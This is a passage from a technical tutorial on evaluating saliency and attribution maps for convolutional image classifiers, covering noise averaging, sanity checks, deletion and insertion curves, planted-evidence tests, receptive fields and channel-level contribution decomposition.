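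For a hidden-layer map, the gradient is backpropagated only through the layers after the chosen one. If a single linear layer follows, the gradient is the same for every image and cannot shatter. Choosing a later layer therefore removes this noise but leaves the intervening layers unexplained.

The apparent noise in early maps may not all be noise. Melander and colleagues added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately in ResNet-50. In early layers, channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative totals too, and this link weakened with depth. Random gradient signs would produce this pattern, but they suggest instead that early channels may need both signs to remove correlations between neighbouring parts of an image, much as cells in the retina do. They used integrated gradients with ten steps, which averages out some of the noise, but neither explanation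 has been decisively tested.

They also tried gradient times activation and SmoothGrad (described next) in place of integrated gradients. With all three methods, the contributions were concentrated at fewer positions than the activations were, so this finding is unlikely to come from one method's noise.

### Averaging over noisy copies

*SmoothGrad* averages the maps computed from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. If the unwanted part of the gradient varies independently between copies, averaging 50 copies reduces it by a factor of about seven but takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

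The effect on a near tie depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the noise that reaches the two activations in a pooling window is independent, with a standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying the average gradients by the original activations gives the following scores:

| Activations | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.9 | 3.80, 1.17 | 2.64, 2.31 |
| 5, 1 | 5, 0 | 4.99, 0.00 |

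Unlike proportional sharing, averaging barely changes the result when there is a clear winner. In a near tie, the split depends partly on the user's choice of $\sigma$, which the network does not determine.

Averaging can remove signal when the noise destroys the features the network detected. For example, a channel that responds to a fine texture such as fur may stop activating once the pixels are noisy enough. The average map would then highlight the dog's outline but omit its coat. A simple precaution is to record the class score for every noisy copy and reduce the noise if the score drops far below its original value.

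SmoothGrad also does not remove a checkerboard caused by uneven coverage. A stride-2 convolution of width 1 skips the same positions in every noisy copy of the input, so their scores are zero in every map and in the average.

MONAI, a library for medical imaging, sets the standard deviation of the noise to a chosen fraction of the image's range of values, so the same setting adds different amounts of noise to images with different ranges. It also has an option to square each gradient before averaging. If a gradient is 3 in half the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0, but the average of the squares is 9. Squaring is unsuitable for position scores because it makes unstable gradients look important and discards their sign.

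### Filtering out high frequencies

Another way to smooth a map, which takes less computation, is to treat it as a sum of waves and remove the shortest ones. In *Saliency strikes back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues attributed much of the weakness of gradient-based maps to high-frequency noise. They chose a cut-off frequency for each network architecture and reported that filtering improved several existing methods. This supports filtering pixel-level maps, where a 224 × 224 grid still has many frequencies left after the highest are removed.

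The argument is weaker on a hidden grid. A checkerboard is the shortest wave a grid can hold, but an isolated strong cell also contains that wave. In a row of 14 positions where one scores 8 and the rest score 0, deleting only the shortest wave lowers the peak to 7.43 and gives the other positions alternating scores of 0.57 and −0.57. The filter therefore adds a faint checkerboard to a map that had none. A lower cut-off removes more of the peak and spreads the rest over more cells.

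A filter that preserves the map's average also preserves its sum, so checking the sum can't detect errors that filtering introduces in individual scores. Removing a few of the cells where the filtered and unfiltered maps differ most would show which map better matches the network's behaviour.

### Telling an artefact from a finding

Shifting the image by one pixel tests for near ties. On a 14 × 14 grid laid over 224 pixels, each cell spans 16 pixels, so a one-pixel shift should barely change the map. If a bright cell jumps to its neighbour while the class score stays almost the same, it means little which of the two cells is bright. Strided layers before the chosen one can also make the activations jump, so the activations need checking too. If they hardly changed, the jump in the map comes from the gradient.

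Shifting the image by one whole cell helps show whether a checkerboard comes from the photograph or from a later stride. One cell is 16 pixels here, or one pixel at a layer with the same resolution as the image. It is best to crop both versions from a larger photograph, since filling the gap with black creates a new edge. Away from the borders, the activations move by one cell, and so does a pattern that comes from the photograph, while a pattern caused by a later stride stays in place. If the scores along a row are 0, 4, 0, 4 both before and after the shift, the pattern comes from the stride.

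The pattern's period also helps identify its cause. A stride of 2 directly after the chosen layer gives a pattern that repeats every two cells, and a second stride-2 layer further on can add one that repeats every four. A photograph of a fence might produce a similar pattern by coincidence, so it helps to average the absolute scores over a few hundred varied images. Averaging blurs the objects together, while a grid pattern stays in the same cells. Comparing the averages for odd and even rows and columns shows how strong the grid pattern is.

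The map from the layer just after the pooling or strided layer shows how much of the pattern matters. If a bright region is still present in that map, its approximate location doesn't depend on how the gradient passed through the pooling or strided layer. If two neighbouring cells score 40 and −38 before pooling and the cell that replaces them scores 2, the two scores mostly cancel, and the bright spot gives a reader little reason to look for an object there.

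## Testing a map before relying on it

A map without stripes or speckle may still have little to do with how the network reached its class score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using the network. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. A convincing picture is therefore weak evidence, and it makes sense to run checks that take seconds before those that need a new network.

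### Changing the class

The quickest check is to compute the map for the highest-scoring class and again for the lowest-scoring one. The activations are the same both times, so any difference comes from the gradients. If the two maps match, neither can explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

Rebuffi and colleagues ran this check on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, measuring the rank correlation between the maps for the top and bottom classes. For one photograph, these classes were Cardigan Welsh corgi and black widow spider. Guided backpropagation, which also discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave correlations close to 1 at all layers, so its maps barely depended on the class. Gradient times activation and the other methods that sum over channels gave negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the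 negative correlations to the voting described earlier, in which the network has learned to count evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

A correlation near zero is the wrong target for maps of contributions. Rebuffi and colleagues wanted it because the spider isn't in the photograph, so they thought its map should be uninformative. But if a network has two classes and $S_2 = -S_1$, every position score changes sign with the class, and two correct maps have a correlation of −1. Similarly, a corgi's fur can be strong evidence against a spider, and a correct map for "spider" then has negative scores on the fur. To bring the correlations closer to zero, Rebuffi and colleagues took one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map. This worked for nearly all methods, but the resulting map explains a network with slightly different weights.

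The check works best on unclipped maps of the class score. Clipping removes the opposition between classes, and using the training loss instead of the class score can exaggerate it. It also helps to add a third map, for a class related to the top one. A high correlation between the maps for "corgi" and "spider" is worrying, but one between the maps for two dog breeds is not, because the breeds share a lot of evidence.

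A change in the map when the class changes is only weak evidence that the map is reliable. Grad-CAM maps pass this test, yet they can still highlight a part of the image that the network cannot use.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the image, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as the learned weights disappear. They tested the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were random.

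Gradient times input gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute values of the map still correlated with the original. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Draelos and Carin describe this as failing the test, but Adebayo and colleagues list only guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM as failures. They worry that a person looking at a gradient-times-input map wouldn't notice that the network had lost its training.

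They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, but its gradient-times-input maps still showed the digit's shape, with many signs changed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same for an AlexNet trained on random labels, where a "3" remained visible. Multiplying by the image seems to cause this. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left this multiplication out of integrated gradients, the maps from a random-label network looked random, with almost no trace of the digit.

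Draelos and Carin reply that HiResCAM avoids the problem because it never multiplies by the raw image. That is true, but the same arithmetic applies to any activations. Suppose that randomising the later layers makes the gradients at a position independent of one another, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$. The position score then also has a mean of zero, and its standard deviation is

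$$\tau\sqrt{\sum_k a_{ijk}^2}$$

The sign of each score is random, but its size still increases with the strength of the activations. A position whose activations are ten times as strong as another's will typically have a score ten times as large in absolute value, whatever the later layers have learned. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern at the pixel level.

How much this matters depends on how the activations look. Channels in the first layers respond to edges and colours, so a picture of activation strength resembles a drawing of the photograph, and a blank sky stays blank in every map. The reply from Draelos and Carin therefore gives little protection in these layers. Deeper layers have coarser grids and respond to more specific features, so less of the photograph can show through, but activation strength can still be concentrated on the main object.

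Rebuffi and colleagues tried the test on gradient times activation in VGG16. The maps gradually lost their focus on the object, and they looked random by the time the randomisation had passed conv4_3, the last convolution in the fourth of the network's five blocks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it consists of maps for only three photographs, without correlations, and Adebayo and colleagues had shown how easily people misjudge such pictures.

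The last convolutional layer of a ResNet needs particular care because only one layer of weights follows it, and every position shares those weights. Suppose two channels have activations of 4 and 2 on a dog and 1 and 0.5 on the grass. With trained weights of 1 and 0.5, the position scores are 5 on the dog and 1.25 on the grass. Random weights of 0.3 and −0.1 give scores of 1 and 0.25, which is the same map rescaled. Random weights of −0.3 and 0.1 give that map with its signs reversed. Over many random draws, the correlation with the original map averages about zero, even though every map has either the original pattern or the same pattern with its signs reversed. It is therefore better to record the absolute correlation for each draw than to average the signed correlations.

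Each of these maps gives the exact contributions in the network it was computed from, and the networks share the same activations. A map that fails the weight test can therefore still be accurate, but its visible pattern comes mostly from the activations and isn't evidence of what the final layer learned. This makes a map of activation strength, $\sqrt{\sum_k a_{ijk}^2}$, a useful comparison. Where the two maps look the same, the gradients have added little beyond the sign.

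It helps to start by randomising only the layers after the chosen one. This leaves the activations unchanged, so any change in the map comes from the gradients. Randomising the earlier layers as well changes both the activations and the gradients.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The class and weight tests can expose a map that ignores the network, but they don't measure whether it ranks the right places highest. Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, are the usual way to measure this. For deletion, a program removes pixels from the image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. The result is the area under the curve,

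$$\int_0^1 p_c(x_{-f})\,df$$

where $x_{-f}$ is the image without its highest-scoring fraction $f$ of pixels. A small area is good because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion goes the other way, restoring the pixels in the same order to an empty image, and a large area is good. In the version that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, deletion sets pixels to zero while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

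Suppose a program removes a quarter of an image's pixels at a time, starting with those a map scores highest. With one map, the probability goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, and the area under the curve is 0.28. With another, it goes 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, and the area is 0.64. The first map ranks the pixels that matter higher. Neither area means much alone, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the curve for a random order as a reference line.

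The areas also depend on the network's initial confidence. If every probability on the first curve were half as large, the area would be half as large too, though the map would be no better. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the detector's confidence and the deletion area on 600 pedestrian detections, using EigenCAM, a map computed from activations alone. Comparing two maps on the same images avoids this problem, but it remains when one map's areas are compared between easy and hard images.

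The curves depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or squaring the positive ones, leaves the curves unchanged, so a good result doesn't support claims about how much more one position matters than another. The order can also be partly arbitrary. On a 7 × 7 grid, all 1,024 pixels under a cell have the same score unless smooth enlargement has introduced artificial differences, and clipping leaves every negative position tied at zero. Deleting whole cells in order of their unclipped scores avoids both problems.

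A more basic objection is that a photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall for that reason alone, even if the missing pixels did not support the class. Blurring the pixels instead makes the change less abrupt but may leave some of the evidence in place.

One test uses retraining. Rebuffi and colleagues credit it to Hooker and colleagues (2018), who removed pixels from images, trained new classifiers on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Because these classifiers were trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information about the class that the classifiers couldn't get elsewhere. However, the test may not show which pixels the original network used. If that network recognised dogs by their ears and the map correctly highlighted the ears, a new network could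 learn to use the tails and do just as well. The map would look useless despite being right. Retraining also takes far too much computation to check a single map, so it is more suitable for comparing methods.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used deletion with proper controls to test explanation maps. They trained classifiers to recognise nine patterns in wafer maps, 64 × 64 images showing which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. They explained two convolutional networks with Grad-CAM and a small vision transformer with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the transformer's layers. As a control they ran RISE, which applies 4,000 random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability of the class when that mask is applied. The table gives deletion areas, where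 lower is better.

| Network | Its usual map | Random order | RISE | Its usual map, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Vision transformer | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM did no better than deleting pixels at random. RISE reached much lower areas on the same networks, so the networks were not immune to deletion. The test somewhat favors RISE, though, because RISE's masks also darken pixels to zero. The last column shows that the results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Jia and colleagues used blurred pixels instead of zeros, the transformer went from best to worst of these three.

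Gradient times activation would probably not have done better than Grad-CAM for the ResNet. Jia and colleagues took the activations that feed the classifier, and if the network ends in the usual average pooling, Grad-CAM there is the clipped map of position scores, up to a constant factor. They also report that removing the clipping made no material difference to the ranking of the networks. The answer is less clear for the DenseNet, because they took the output of the last dense block, and a standard DenseNet has another normalisation and ReLU after it.

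The coarse grid is the more likely cause. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 normally shrink an image 32-fold along each side, which would leave a 2 × 2 grid here. Four scores are too few to rank 4,096 pixels, and Jia and colleagues describe the ResNet's maps as a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner for every class. The scores could be exactly right as contributions and still be useless for choosing which pixels to delete. The audit is therefore good evidence against showing such a map to an engineer as a picture of the defect, but much weaker evidence that the scores are wrong.

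The order reversed on a second dataset, of 256 × 256 photographs of manufactured objects. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.413 for the ResNet and 0.671 for the DenseNet, against 0.886 and 0.938 for RISE. A finer grid would help explain this, but these networks also started from ImageNet weights and had an easier task, classifying objects as defective or not.

A random order may be too weak a baseline. In the Pointing Game, a method that always picks the middle of the image can do well without using the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) therefore argues for scoring maps against the best trivial control. It also notes that several methods beat a random baseline in classifying photographs of objects, so the wafer result should not be taken as typical.

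Some newer methods produce a map by searching for regions that score well on these same tests. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, treat insertion and deletion as the operational test of faithfulness and choose small sets of regions by how strongly the network responds to them alone. In one example this raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. When a method optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, a high score mainly confirms that the search worked. Gradient times activation is computed without altered images, so a good score is more informative, although it will usually be lower than the scores of methods that search.

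### Overlap with objects

Many papers test a map by checking whether it highlights the right object. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) concludes from Grad-CAM maps that its plant-disease classifier relies on the diseased parts of leaves and not on the background. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) similarly concludes that its network relies on the signer's hand, but it also reports deletion, insertion and weight randomisation tests, because a plausible map is not itself evidence that the network used the highlighted region.

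The extra tests are needed because the inference assumes that the map is accurate. If a map highlights a lesion, either the network used the lesion, or the map is wrong and the network used something else. Overlap with the lesion doesn't distinguish between these cases. A lack of overlap doesn't show that the map is wrong either, because a network may recognise an object by its surroundings. Draelos and Carin therefore reject intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure described earlier, as a test of explanations. Using it that way assumes that the network relies on the object, which is often what people use the map to find out.

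On their ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM had a higher average IoU than gradient times activation, even though gradient times activation gives the exact map. They used the most favourable threshold for each method and class, so a poor choice of threshold doesn't explain the gap.

They also had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site compare the two maps for 250 randomly chosen pairs of image and class. The maps appeared side by side, in random order and without labels. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, for a total of 3,750 answers. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. The table compares their answers on focus with the IoU for a few classes. All figures are percentages, and the answers don't add up to 100 because workers could also call the two maps similar.

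| Class | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, exact map | Grad-CAM more focused | Exact map more focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 36.3 | 28.3 | 80 | 13 |
| Airplane | 36.0 | 36.0 | 60 | 14 |
| Train | 41.5 | 43.0 | 62 | 16 |
| Bus | 48.3 | 45.6 | 38 | 47 |
| Potted plant | 19.5 | 15.0 | 40 | 45 |

Grad-CAM had its largest IoU advantage over the exact map for sofas and none for airplanes, yet by the L2 comparison described earlier, its maps were closest to the network's computation for sofas and furthest from it for airplanes. Overlap evidently doesn't indicate accuracy here. The workers' judgements don't match overlap very well either. They preferred the map with the lower IoU for buses and potted plants (the exact map) and for trains (Grad-CAM). With only 250 pairs spread over 20 classes, some of these reversals may be chance, but asking people which map looks better focused clearly can't replace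 checking the network.

Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their photographs of manufactured objects, which come with outlines of the defects. The transformer's maps had the highest IoU with the defects, 0.244, but the worst deletion area, 0.770. The ResNet's maps had an IoU of 0.133 and the best deletion area, 0.413. Because the maps come from different networks, the comparison can't distinguish a bad map from a network that relies on the wrong part of the image.

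Overlap becomes useful once there are other reasons to trust the map. Draelos and Carin suggest using the IoU of a provably exact map to judge the network, and they interpret their low IoU values as a sign that the networks rely partly on the background. They may be right, but IoU can also be low because a classifier identifies dogs by their faces alone, or because a map is too coarse to follow an outline. The share of the positive scores that lies outside the object measures reliance on the background more directly.

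A proof can establish that a method is faithful at the last layer of certain networks. For everything else, the method can be tested in experiments where the right answer is known beforehand. Draelos and Carin are therefore too strict when they write that only a proof can establish faithfulness.

### Planting evidence

The most convincing of these experiments is to train a network on photographs containing evidence one has planted. For example, one could add a small red square to the bottom right corner of every training photograph of a sheep, and to no others. The network will probably learn to use the square, but this needs checking. If it has, pasting the square onto a photograph of a horse should raise the score for "sheep", and painting over it in a photograph of a sheep should lower the score. If neither happens, the network isn't using the square, and a map that doesn't highlight it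 is correct.

The next step is to compute the map for "sheep" on the same photograph with and without the square, and subtract the second map from the first. Suppose the class score is 9 with the square and 4 without. At a layer where the position scores add up to the class score minus a fixed bias, the differences must add up to 5, so their total only checks the program. The location of the differences tests the map. If 4.5 of the 5 units are in the cells around the bottom right corner, the map has located the evidence well. If they are spread over the whole grid, earlier layers have carried information about the square into other cells, and a reader who treated each cell as a patch of the photograph would be misled. At an earlier layer, the differences may not add up to 5, and comparing their total with 5 shows how far the amounts can be trusted.

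The opposite experiment is to add the square to half the photographs in every class, so that it carries no information about the class and the network should learn to disregard it. If pasting and removing the square barely changes the class score, large differences between the maps with and without it would be suspicious. They wouldn't necessarily be errors, because positive and negative effects in different cells could cancel. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, gives a firmer guarantee because its architecture prevents it from using the lower half of the image, regardless of training.

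Rebuffi and colleagues mention two published benchmarks of this general kind. Yang and Kim (2019) evaluate attribution methods by *relative feature importance*, and Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019) offer a dataset designed to measure the accuracy of visual explanations. Relative importance is useful because it can be tested without knowing exactly how much each feature contributes. For example, one could paste objects onto photographs of landscapes, then train one network to name the object and another to name the landscape. The object should matter more to the first network than to the second, so a method fails to show this difference if its maps give the object the same share in both.

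A network may not use a planted feature, even when we know where the feature is. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* describes earlier work in which researchers trained detectors of artificial images on whole-image labels, then compared the detectors' maps with regions that an image generator had edited. The edited region is the fake part, but an edit may leave faint traces elsewhere in the file, and a detector could be using those. Without a check such as pasting the edited region into an untouched photograph, this test, like IoU, assumes that the network relies on the marked region.

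A planted square is also easier to find than most natural evidence. It is small, bright and always in the same place, whereas a network may recognise a real sheep by a combination of wool, grass and posture spread over many cells. A method can find the square and still miss natural evidence, so it is worth repeating the experiment with a fainter mark, or with two marks that indicate the class only when both are present. In the two-mark test, either mark alone should have little effect on the class score, and the position scores should show the problems with interactions described earlier.

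The result applies to the retrained network and, by analogy, to others with the same architecture, layer and settings. It can't establish that the map someone wants to use is accurate, because that map comes from a network in which nobody planted the evidence. The closest equivalent test for that map is to remove the positions it scores as important inside the hidden layer and check whether the class score changes by the predicted amount.

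## Reading a map through image regions, channels and features

Suppose a map has passed these tests and one cell, drawn over a dog's ear, scores well above the rest. The score supports only the claim that, to first order, zeroing the activations in that cell would lower the class score by about that amount. It is not evidence that the activations came from the pixels beneath the cell or that they represent an ear. Most readers would assume both and say that the network recognised the dog by its ear.

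### The pixels behind a cell

The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of input pixels that can affect its activations. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size from the layers' window widths and strides. If the field is $r_l$ cells wide at the output of layer $l$, which has window width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, its width at the layer's input is

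$$r_{l-1} = s_l\,r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

In a network with two 3 × 3 convolutions followed by 2 × 2 pooling with a stride of 2, each output cell depends on 6 × 6 pixels. Traced backwards from the cell, the receptive field widens from 1 to 2 at the pooling layer, then to 4 and 6 at the convolutions. An overlay, however, would show the cell as a patch of only 2 × 2 pixels.

The gap is far larger in a deep network. The *receptive field* software library lists a receptive field 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, with neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. The field extends about 241 pixels in each direction from its centre, so in a 224 × 224 photograph even a corner cell can depend on every pixel.

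Most of those pixels have little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li, Urtasun and colleagues, 2017) found that influence follows a bell curve around the centre, and that the region with a real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. One reason is that a central pixel has many more paths to the cell than a pixel at the edge. In one dimension, 50 convolutions of width 3 with equal weights have a field 101 positions wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 23. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on medical image reconstruction, makes the same point about a shallow network with a theoretical field of 49 × 49 pixels.

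### Tracing one cell in one photograph

A bell curve describes typical influence, but a reader wants to know which pixels produced the activations in this photograph. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trace them back one layer at a time. They treat all the activations at a position as one vector, $v_j$. A convolution computes this vector as a sum of parts, with one part $\hat v_{i \to j}$ from each position $i$ in its window. The *sharing ratio*

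$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\hat v_{i \to j} \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

measures how much of the vector each part supplies, and the ratios for one vector sum to 1. If two positions supply (3, 0) and (0, 4), the vector is (3, 4) and the ratios are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The method gives each position a map of its effective pixels by adding up the maps of the positions below it, weighted by these ratios. At the bottom, each pixel's map is just that pixel.

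To explain a class, Kim and colleagues combine the pixel maps of all the positions in the last grid. Each position's weight is its Grad-CAM score minus the average for all classes, with negative results set to zero. They tested the maps on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. On a measure of fidelity to the network, a 28 × 28 version scored 0.142 for ResNet-50, against 0.128 for the coarser heatmap from ordinary Grad-CAM. The version traced all the way to the pixels looked the most detailed but scored only 0.082. VGG16 showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.206, 0.175 and 0.069. Kim and colleagues present their framework as a source of plausible explanations and do not claim formal causal identification.

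Sharing ratios have two further weaknesses as an explanation of a position score. First, they describe the whole vector, although the class score may depend on only part of it. If the class has a nonzero weight on the first channel in the example and zero weight on the second, the whole score comes from the first position, but that position's ratio is still 0.36. Second, the ratios depend on the channels' arbitrary units. Multiplying the first channel by ten and compensating in the next layer changes the ratios to 0.98 and 0.02 without changing any class score.

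An appendix by Melander and colleagues contains a formula that avoids both problems. It divides each activation among the pixels with integrated gradients, then multiplies each share by the gradient of the class score. For pixel $m$, with value $x_m$ in the photograph and $x'_m$ in a baseline image, the share of one product is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}\,(x_m - x'_m)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a_{ijk}}{\partial x_m}\,dt$$

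where the integral runs along the path from the baseline image to the photograph. Summing over channels gives a pixel map for one position. Its values add up to the position score, with the baseline image's activations as the baseline instead of zero. They used a version that takes less computation for their own pictures, so the practical value of this one remains to be shown.

Location is an even poorer guide to what produced a score in vision transformers, where attention mixes information from the whole image in early layers. Kim and colleagues describe a feature they labelled "despair" that responded most strongly at an irrelevant patch of background, while the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Convolutional networks spread information more gradually, but the score of a late-layer cell over the sofa can still come from the dog beside it.

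### Which channels made up the score

If two channels have products of +5 and −5 at a position, the products sum to zero, the same as for two inactive channels. The separate positive and negative maps suggested earlier show this cancellation, but not which channels are responsible. Listing the channels with the largest positive and negative products at that position identifies them.

The list needs some context, because a late layer may have 2,048 channels. If the five largest positive products total 1.5 and all the positive products total 6, the list covers only a quarter of the supporting evidence. It also helps to report

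$$\frac{|P_{ij}|}{\sum_k |g_{ijk}\,a_{ijk}|}$$

which is 1 when every product has the same sign and close to 0 when they nearly cancel. For the products 1.2, −1 and 0 in the first section, it is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09.

A reader cannot interpret a channel number without knowing what the channel detects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs channels with images optimised to activate them strongly. Olah and colleagues prefer these images to verbal labels because words lose detail. GoogLeNet, for instance, has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings. Other units respond to unrelated things, such as both cats and cars, so a large product from one of them does not show which the network detected.

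### Other ways to add up the products

The products from one image form a block, and a position map is only one way to summarise it. The table lists the products from the earlier 2 × 2 example. Each row sums to a position score, and each column sums to a channel score.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
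| Bottom right | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Channel score | −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Olah and colleagues built interactive displays for both kinds of sum. For each position, they computed scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These are too many to read, so they used dimensionality reduction to compress them into a coloured overlay. Readers can point at a position to list the classes it supports most, and see when other dog breeds get as much support as "Labrador retriever".

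The displays also include scores between hidden layers. A reader can select a channel and see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later ones it supports most. Olah and colleagues used gradient times activation here too, but Kim and colleagues found that integrated gradients identified the influential features better. They tested both methods on 100 images by deleting and inserting features in one layer of ResNet-50 and measuring how well a target feature in a later layer survived.

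Position scores give locations without detectors, and channel scores give detectors without locations. To get both, Olah and colleagues arranged the activations as a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. They then used *non-negative matrix factorisation* to approximate it with a few groups:

$$a_{ijk} \approx \sum_n u_{nij}\,v_{nk}$$

Here $u_n$ is a pattern of positions, $v_n$ is a pattern of channels, and neither contains negative numbers. The score of group $n$ is

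$$\sum_{i,j,k} g_{ijk}\,u_{nij}\,v_{nk}$$

One group might combine several channels that respond to ears, at the cells over both ears. The group scores add up to the same total as the position scores, apart from the error in the approximation.

These groups have to be recomputed for every image. Positive and negative products can still cancel within a group, because the factorisation uses only the activations. A group that contained channel 1 at the top left and bottom right of the table would score −1, hiding products of 2 and −3. Olah and colleagues suggest factorising the attributions instead when the aim is to explain what caused the current output. Negative products would then need special handling, since non-negative factorisation can't represent them directly.

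They had considerable reservations about their displays, which they called speculative. They described sums over positions or channels as "extremely lossy" and estimated that checking the many channels with small effects would take a person hours. They also questioned whether a channel keeps the same meaning across images and whether any existing attribution method can be trusted. They argued that a display should not lead people to wrong conclusions about the network, and that theirs could be improved.

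Gradient-times-activation scores measure effects on the class score, which can rise without the probability rising. Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* nonetheless describes the floppy ear as increasing the probability of "Labrador retriever".

### Contribution decomposition

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Melander and colleagues extended channel scores from single photographs to a whole dataset. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they computed how much each hidden unit in selected blocks of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score. They mainly used integrated gradients with 10 steps, then summed the contributions over positions to get one score per channel for each image. This took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a method closely related to gradient times activation.

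To measure how many channels mattered, they used the Hoyer index. For a list $c$ of $n$ channel contributions, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert c \rVert_1 / \lVert c \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert c \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer they examined, and became sparser with depth. They concluded that only a small subset of channels matters to each classification.

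That conclusion is safer for late layers than for early ones. Early channels tend to have large positive and negative contributions, which can cancel and leave a channel with a small sum even when it matters. Late channels more often push the score mainly in one direction, so less cancels out.

They next looked for channels that act together, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of patterns. It rebuilt each image's list of channel contributions from patterns they call modes, each with a non-negative weight for every channel. They allowed three times as many modes as channels, and a threshold switched off weakly used modes. The reconstructions captured about 85% of the variance on average.

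The modes describe only positive contributions, so they show which channels jointly support a class but not which ones oppose it. The paper is inconsistent about when it separates positive from negative contributions. The main text separates them before summing over positions, while a formula in the supplement sums first. A channel with +8 at one position and −3 at another would count as 8 under the first rule and 5 under the second.

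Contribution modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations, particularly in intermediate layers. The autoencoder received no class labels, but each contribution measures an effect on the score of the class that the network chose. The gradient therefore added information about that class to the contributions but not to the activations, which makes the closer match less surprising.

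The ablation results are better evidence because they show what happens when channels are removed. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the most closely correlated mode and removed its highest-weighted channels. For "black widow", they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes. Accuracy fell greatly on black widows and hardly changed on other classes. Across the classes they tested, eliminating a class took fewer channels when they were chosen using contribution modes rather than activation modes. The effect increased sharply between blocks 6 and 7. In blocks 12 to 15, the same approach eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs of any breed but didn't affect most other classes.

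They also tried the reverse, keeping only the selected channels. The reduced network still classified black widows correctly and failed on other classes. This is less convincing, because a network that classified every photograph as a black widow would produce the same accuracies. Counting how often the reduced network classified other animals as black widows would show whether it was doing this.

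Summing over space made this dataset-wide analysis possible. Channel 39 applies the same detector in every photograph, so its contributions can be averaged, compared between classes and tested by removing the channel. The cell in row 3, column 4, by contrast, may contain an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. The sum discards location, so Melander and colleagues recovered it in a separate step, using gradient times input restricted to routes through a mode's channels. The resulting maps for two violin-related modes highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. The researchers kept only positive values, filtered out noise and increased the contrast sevenfold, so the maps are more useful for naming a mode than for measuring its effect.

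For a single photograph, the products can be summed both ways, since this takes almost no extra computation once they are in memory.

### A worked reading

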